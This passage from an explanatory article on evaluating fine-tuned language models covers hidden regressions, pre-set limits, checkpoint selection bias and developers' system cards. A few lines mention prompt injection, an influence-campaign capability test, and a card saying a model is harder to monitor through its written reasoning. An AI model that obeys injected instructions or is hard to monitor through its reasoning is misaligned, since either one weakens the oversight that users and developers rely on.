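| The largest fall on any test or topic | The ability most likely to cause trouble |
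| The weights and units behind any aggregate | How far the result depends on the evaluator's choices |
| Test version, scoring rule, prompts, settings and judge | A change in setup that looks like a change in the model |

Differences in evaluation setup can change scores more than training does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from different evaluation software and is larger than the arithmetic loss in the invented example.

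The name of a test can also be too vague. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis published for one part of MATH-500. A reader who knew only the name "MATH" might compare that figure with a score on different problems.

### A full report on the invented model

Suppose the medical model lost 30 of the base model's correct medical answers and gained 100 new ones, and that its helpfulness marks were the ones in the earlier example with two means of 4.6. The results table would then look like this:

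| Test | Items | Base | Fine-tuned | Change (95% interval) | Headroom | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 500 | 62% | 76% | +14 (+9.7 to +18.3) | 38 | 30 | 100 |
| General knowledge | 500 | 97% | 96% | −1 (−3.0 to +1.0) | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 500 | 90% | 78% | −12 (−15.6 to −8.4) | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Mean of the three | 1,500 | 83.0 | 83.3 | +0.3 (−1.6 to +2.3) | 17 | 120 | 125 |
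| Helpfulness (1–5) | 500 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 (−0.11 to +0.11) | 0.4 | – | – |

The accuracy intervals use paired answers, and the helpfulness interval treats the two sets of marks as independent. Below the table, the evaluator would add a few notes:

- The largest fall was 12 points, in arithmetic. On the 100 questions about converting units, accuracy fell from 90% to 48%.
- Before training, the developer set a limit of 5 points on any fall in arithmetic. The whole interval lies beyond that limit, so the model fails.
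- The share of helpfulness marks at the top of the scale rose from 60% to 90%, and the share at the bottom rose from 0% to 10%.
- The mean gives each accuracy test a weight of one third and uses percentage points.
- Both models answered the same items with the same prompts and settings, and the same judge marked them. (A real report would give the versions.)

If a developer reported only that "average performance improved", a hospital would have no reason to suspect that the model now gets more than half of its unit conversions wrong, or that one answer in ten got the lowest mark for helpfulness. The average did rise, from 83.0 to 83.3, but chance could easily explain that difference.

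A statistically clear gain in an average can be just as misleading. The mean of medicine and general knowledge alone rises by 6.5 points, with an interval of 4.1 to 8.9. That improvement is real, but the model still fails on arithmetic, which this mean leaves out. A better one-line summary would be "medical accuracy rose by 14 points, but arithmetic fell by 12, more than its limit allowed".

### Rules to fix before seeing the results

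The same answers can support different conclusions if the evaluator chooses the rules after the answers are in. In the invented example, the mean change is +0.3 in points and −0.19 in log-odds, and leaving out arithmetic makes the mean change a clear gain. The arithmetic loss would be acceptable under a tolerance of 16 points.

A dated plan prevents this. It should list the protected abilities, the largest acceptable drop in each, the definition of the aggregate, and how the developer will choose among saved versions of the model. For the medical model, the plan could be as short as this: "Arithmetic may drop by at most 5 points. Among the versions that meet this limit, we will choose the one with the highest mean score on medicine and general knowledge, then test it on new questions."

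Reuel and colleagues include this kind of advance commitment in their reporting framework, which they based on a review of 52 papers. Their software does not collect it because such decisions rarely appear in published results. They leave it to separate registration systems, so the evaluator has to link the final report to the plan.

The plan should also cover which items the evaluator may exclude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has two good examples. On a legal benchmark, Anthropic excluded 16 of 1,251 problems for data defects it had identified before testing. On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, it found that asking for brevity reduced a common kind of failure, but it still reported the scores obtained without that instruction. If an evaluator has to depart from the plan, for example because an answer key proves wrong, the report should give the results with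 and without the change.

### Picking the best of several versions

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one with the best score. This inflates the reported gain, because the best score is probably partly due to luck on that test.

Suppose every saved version of the medical model has a true accuracy of 76%. With 500 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 1.9 points. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the reported score would average about 78.9%. The gain over the base model would look like 16.9 points instead of 14.

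Versions from the same training run answer many questions alike, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias. If the correlation is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Versions compared | Expected overstatement, independent errors | Expected overstatement, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
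| 20 | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points |

A fresh test set corrects this. The luck that put one version first on the old questions does not carry over to new ones, so its expected score there is its true accuracy of 76%. The developer also has to test the base model on the new questions, but not the rejected versions. If the developer picks a different version because of the new scores, those scores become biased too, and the final version needs another fresh set.

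The same bias makes damage look smaller. If the developer picks the version with the smallest measured fall in arithmetic, the true fall is probably larger.

Small tests make the problem much worse. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500. Choosing by training reward is no safer, since in one of Verma's runs the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

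### False alarms across many tests

The chance of at least one false alarm is 37% with nine independent tests and 64% with 20. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a change has to exceed 3.0 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real losses harder to detect, so it is a poor choice for an evaluation meant to find damage. If one ability truly fell by 5 points and the measured change has a standard error of 2.3, the chance of detecting the loss drops from 58% to 20%.

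It is better to keep the ordinary threshold for the first test and retest each apparent loss on new items. If training changed nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 tests shows a false loss, but only about a 1% chance that a false loss appears again on the new items. Only the flagged abilities need a retest, so it can be larger than the first test. With three times as many items, the evaluator still has a 56% chance of detecting the real 5-point loss at both stages.

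Limits on protected abilities need no such correction, because the model has to pass every one of them. If one ability has truly fallen by 5 points, the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it is within a 5-point limit only about 2.5% of the time. Adding more limits cannot raise that chance, but it does make it harder for a good model to pass. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent limits has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. Evaluators can remedy this by using more items, whereas a correction would widen the intervals and make passing even harder.

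The report should also give the number of tests, including those with uninteresting results. Three significant changes out of five would be strong evidence that training had an effect, but three out of 60 is what chance alone would produce.

### How developers report results now

Developers' reports on their commercial models compare each model with its predecessors. These models differ by much more than fine-tuning, but readers have the same trouble finding losses among many scores.

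Anthropic gives a separate score for each test in its summary table and no overall average. Two of the 14 rows show a decline from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The text describes at least three more that the table leaves out:

| Test | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 53.5% | 50.9% | Different reasoning-effort settings |
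| Toolathlon (using office and web tools) | 79.3% | 77.8% | Safety filters on only for Fable 5.1 |
| GDP.pdf, with tools (professional documents) | 87.1% | 85.1% | – |

Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards. The table also leaves out several gains, including a rise from 70.5% to 73.4% on another programming test, so the omissions don't look like an attempt to hide losses. But someone who read only the table would miss most of the declines.

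The scoring rule can also change the direction of a result. On HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations written by physicians, the raw score rose from 68.9% to 74.2%, but the score adjusted for answer length fell from 63.3% to 62.1%. To its credit, Anthropic uses the less flattering adjusted pair in its summary table, but it does not label the scores as adjusted. A full report should include both the raw and adjusted scores.

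For GMMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, the card gives only the average, which rose from 93.6% to 94.0% in a single trial. The average would have risen by the same amount if accuracy had fallen by 10 points in Yoruba and risen by about 0.65 points in each of the other 41 languages. A developer who cares about a particular language would need the score for that language.

The card gives standard errors for some tests, though not in the summary table. The one for Terminal-Bench-Science shows why a report should count items rather than attempts. Fable 5.1 made 700 attempts, ten at each of 70 scientific tasks. If these had been independent items, the standard error would have been 1.9 points. The standard errors Anthropic reports for the models it tested are larger, at 3.5 to 4.5 points, because models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on most tasks, so more attempts at the same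 tasks add little information.

Anthropic also handles one saturated test well. In a test of how well the model could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in a range associated with a higher risk level. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Models had nearly saturated OpenAI's earlier tests in several safety categories, so the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses harder conversations based on real use. It also drops two older tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are meant to redirect a model. OpenAI could still have used the old tests as easy checks for lost performance.

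OpenAI says that a regression on hate for image prompts "is not statistically significant". The loss may still be real, as with the one-point fall in general knowledge, and readers need the confidence interval to see how large it could be.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI is more open about a decline. It states in the opening summary that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor was. It also notes in a dated change log that it corrected the HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration.

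Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives safety results as changes from the previous version, without the scores. On the text safety test, where lower is better, the result rose by 1.17 points, and the summary says the model "performs similarly". If the starting rate was 1%, violations more than doubled, but if it was 20%, they rose by only about 6%. The next version's card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, is clearer in one respect, because its summary says that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly".

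Reuel and colleagues found that, in about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one organisation had reported results. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. An outside score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the base model again.

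### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, is a shared file format and public database for evaluation results. Each record describes one run and has up to five parts:

1. **Source:** who ran the test, and whether they developed the model.
2. **Model:** which model answered, and through which service or software.
3. **Settings:** for example, the temperature and the maximum answer length.
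4. **Results:** each score, whether higher or lower is better, the possible range, and any standard error or confidence interval.
5. **Individual answers:** an optional file with prompts, answers, reference answers and marks.

The fifth part is the most useful for finding hidden losses. With such files for both models, anyone can count flips, compute paired intervals and regroup the items by topic. Land and Bikel note that benchmark maintainers could also use the files to repeat their search for wrong answer keys. Because a record covers only one run, the evaluator still has to publish the comparison, the limits and the plan separately.

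By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Software automatically converts the output of three common evaluation programs, so contributing can take little work. But converting results to a common format doesn't add information that nobody recorded. On average across 31 source formats, only 30% of records include the number of items and 23% include the temperature. Without the number of items, a reader cannot calculate even a simple standard error from the record.

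Researchers have already found faults by checking individual answers. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores with official results. On one benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. An average would have shown only a small difference. The researchers could not always identify the cause of a mismatch, because the original records often lacked details of how the model had been run.

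### Readers, leaks and costs

A full table can overwhelm someone who only wants to know whether to use the model. Reuel and colleagues address this by showing the same records in two views, one for researchers and one for policy readers. A written report can do much the same. Its opening paragraph should give the main gain, the largest loss and whether the model exceeded any limit. The table should come next, then a link to the individual answers. If there is room for only one sentence, it should include the largest loss.

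Publishing individual answers can also leak test questions into future training data, although Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable link between public test data and saturation. Land and Bikel's audit found one reward model that agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or that its developers may have optimised it too closely for them. They could detect the problem only because they had answers to individual items.

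A workable compromise is to withhold the questions and answers but publish, for each item, a code, its topic and whether each model got it right. Readers can then check every accuracy change, flip count and paired interval in the report. If the code is a hash (a short string calculated from the question's text), other evaluators can confirm that they have the same question. Batzner and colleagues used such hashes to discover that two runs of one benchmark shared no questions despite following the same recipe.

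An outside organisation can also hold a private test. Artificial Analysis runs 120 private problems for the legal benchmark in Anthropic's card. Fable 5.1 fully solved 16.7% of them, compared with 19.1% of the public problems. The private score has a standard error of 3.4 points and the setups differed, so this gap is not evidence of a leak.

The third objection is cost. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they leave out some of the most expensive kinds of testing. The expense comes mainly from testing many versions on many abilities. Reporting the results in full adds little to the cost, because the evaluator has already paid for the answers.

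Developers can avoid most of this testing by working in stages. Running 20 versions and the base model on nine tests of 500 items takes 94,500 answers. Running only the 20 versions on only the medical and arithmetic tests takes 20,000. The best version and the base model then answer fresh items for all nine tests, which adds 9,000. Retesting both models on 1,500 new items to check one apparent loss adds 3,000, for a total of 32,000, or about a third of the original number. The first stage can miss damage to the other seven abilities, so the developer should keep a second candidate in case the best version fails the full set.
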